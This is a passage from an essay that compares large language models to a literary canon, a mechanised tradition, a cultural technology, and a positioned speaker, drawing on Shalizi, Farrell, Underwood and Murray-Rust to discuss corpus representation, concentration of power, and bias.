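Gates's argument is also stronger for a corpus than it was for a syllabus. Adding Portuguese text to a training corpus can make the model work better in Portuguese, whereas adding a Portuguese novel to a university course does not help a Portuguese speaker get into the university. Representation in the data therefore provides some of the access that Guillory cared about, although people may still be unable to afford the model or influence how its owner changes it.

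People who want to spread control more widely disagree about how to do it. Perlow favours public datasets and opposes using copyright to keep books out of training, partly because stricter ownership would restrict the sharing of culture. Te Hiku Media takes nearly the opposite approach with its guardianship licence. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that if small, cheap models could do much of the work of large ones, power would be less concentrated whatever the law required.

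### Mechanised tradition

If the canon comparison leaves out so much, another description may work better. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a set of slides, argues in five steps that generative AI is a mechanical form of tradition:

1. Generative AI retrieves and combines information.
2. It generates text by formula.
3. Much of human culture is formulaic too, and that is fine.
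4. Formulas are traditions.
5. Generative AI therefore mechanises tradition.

In an earlier essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) points out that scientific papers follow a rigid pattern because readers want to find the methods quickly. People normally learn such patterns by reading many examples and imitating them. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to one person, and intellect, which is intelligence a community has stored in shared forms. Barzun's example was the alphabet, which millions of people have learned but could never have invented. Shalizi thinks models give people access to intellect rather than creative intelligence. Newer models do more original work than that contrast suggests, but the essay's account of conventions still holds.

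A model can learn from writing that no critic would put in a canon, such as thousands of job applications that show it how to write one. Because it learns general patterns, a gap in what it represents can also be hard to see. Readers can check a syllabus and see that a book is missing, but a model that has retained nothing about the Orlenz lace school may have learned the pattern of local histories well enough to invent a charitable founder and a plausible closing date.

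Shalizi says less about how some traditions got into the model and others did not. In a footnote, however, Shalizi observes that developers can deliberately "tilt" the mix of text in a corpus rather than reproduce it, and that learning from human feedback already does this to some extent.

### A cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to printing and libraries. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. A model similarly summarises a huge body of writing, and tends to be least accurate about whatever was rare in it.

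Unlike a canon, a model can also transform the material it summarises, for instance by turning a plain argument into an ornate one. Comparing models with earlier technologies also brings out an economic conflict that debates about the canon mostly ignored, in which writers and distributors need each other but each would like to pay the other less. Farrell and colleagues worry that the few companies that own large models could take most of the gains. They note that societies limited the harm from earlier technologies through institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and that these came from long campaigns rather than from the technologies themselves.

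Language models could make culture more uniform or expose people to other ways of life, depending partly on whether developers build systems that combine several different perspectives. The sociologist Max Weber feared that bureaucracy would have the first effect, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would have the second.

Underwood (2025), in *A more interesting upside of AI*, accepts the description but thinks its supporters have made it sound dull. Writing let people step back from speech, compare texts and invent new forms such as the index and the scientific paper. Underwood expects models to let people do something similar with genres and habits of thought. Users of the image generator Midjourney can already create a code for a visual style by choosing between pairs of pictures, then turn the style up or down. In a cruder demonstration, Anthropic adjusted one part of a Claude model's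 internal workings so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could also train models on different languages or historical periods and compare them.

Researchers can change a model's training text and measure the result, as Roland and So did. A literary canon doesn't allow this kind of experiment, because nobody can remove the Romantic poets from a culture and see how its later readers would have turned out. Underwood hopes that people will question models built to spread an ideology and so expose its assumptions, but he admits that the builders might succeed in manipulating the public.

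### Position instead of bias

Murray-Rust and colleagues begin with the point that a bias is a deviation from some standard, but people often call a model biased without naming the standard. They cite a review of 189 papers on AI bias, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term. In one of their examples, a website requires real names, and testing whether the rule treats groups equally can hide earlier questions about what counts as a real name and who decides.

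Murray-Rust and colleagues instead propose *positionality*, a term from feminist philosophy for the position from which someone knows and speaks. They say that companies present their models as speaking from nowhere in particular, while the philosopher Neuman suggests that models might speak from everywhere because they contain so many social identities. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that every model speaks from somewhere, because its developers used a particular corpus and particular raters, and another company may have added its own prompt.

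This account covers parts of a product that have no clear equivalent in a canon, including the hidden prompt and the confident tone of the chat replies. It also draws attention to who has to disclose a position. Murray-Rust and colleagues find that statements about the people behind a model mostly concern those with little power, such as raters and users, while the companies describe their own values only in general terms.

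One objection is that applying the idea to corporate products may seem perverse, because feminist philosophers developed it to explain why people ignored marginalised speakers. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that it can also explain the opposite problem, in which people believe a machine more than they should. Another objection is that a model has no life experience and cannot answer for what it says. They agree, and argue only that people treat the model's output as speech and so need to ask where it comes from.

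Their proposal suits viewpoints better than facts. If a model gives the wrong year for the closing of the lace school, we can check it against the right year and call it an error, but if the model praises the school, there is no neutral answer to compare the praise with. It is more useful to find out whether the praise came from local historians, raters or an instruction in the prompt, because a different person would have to defend it in each case.
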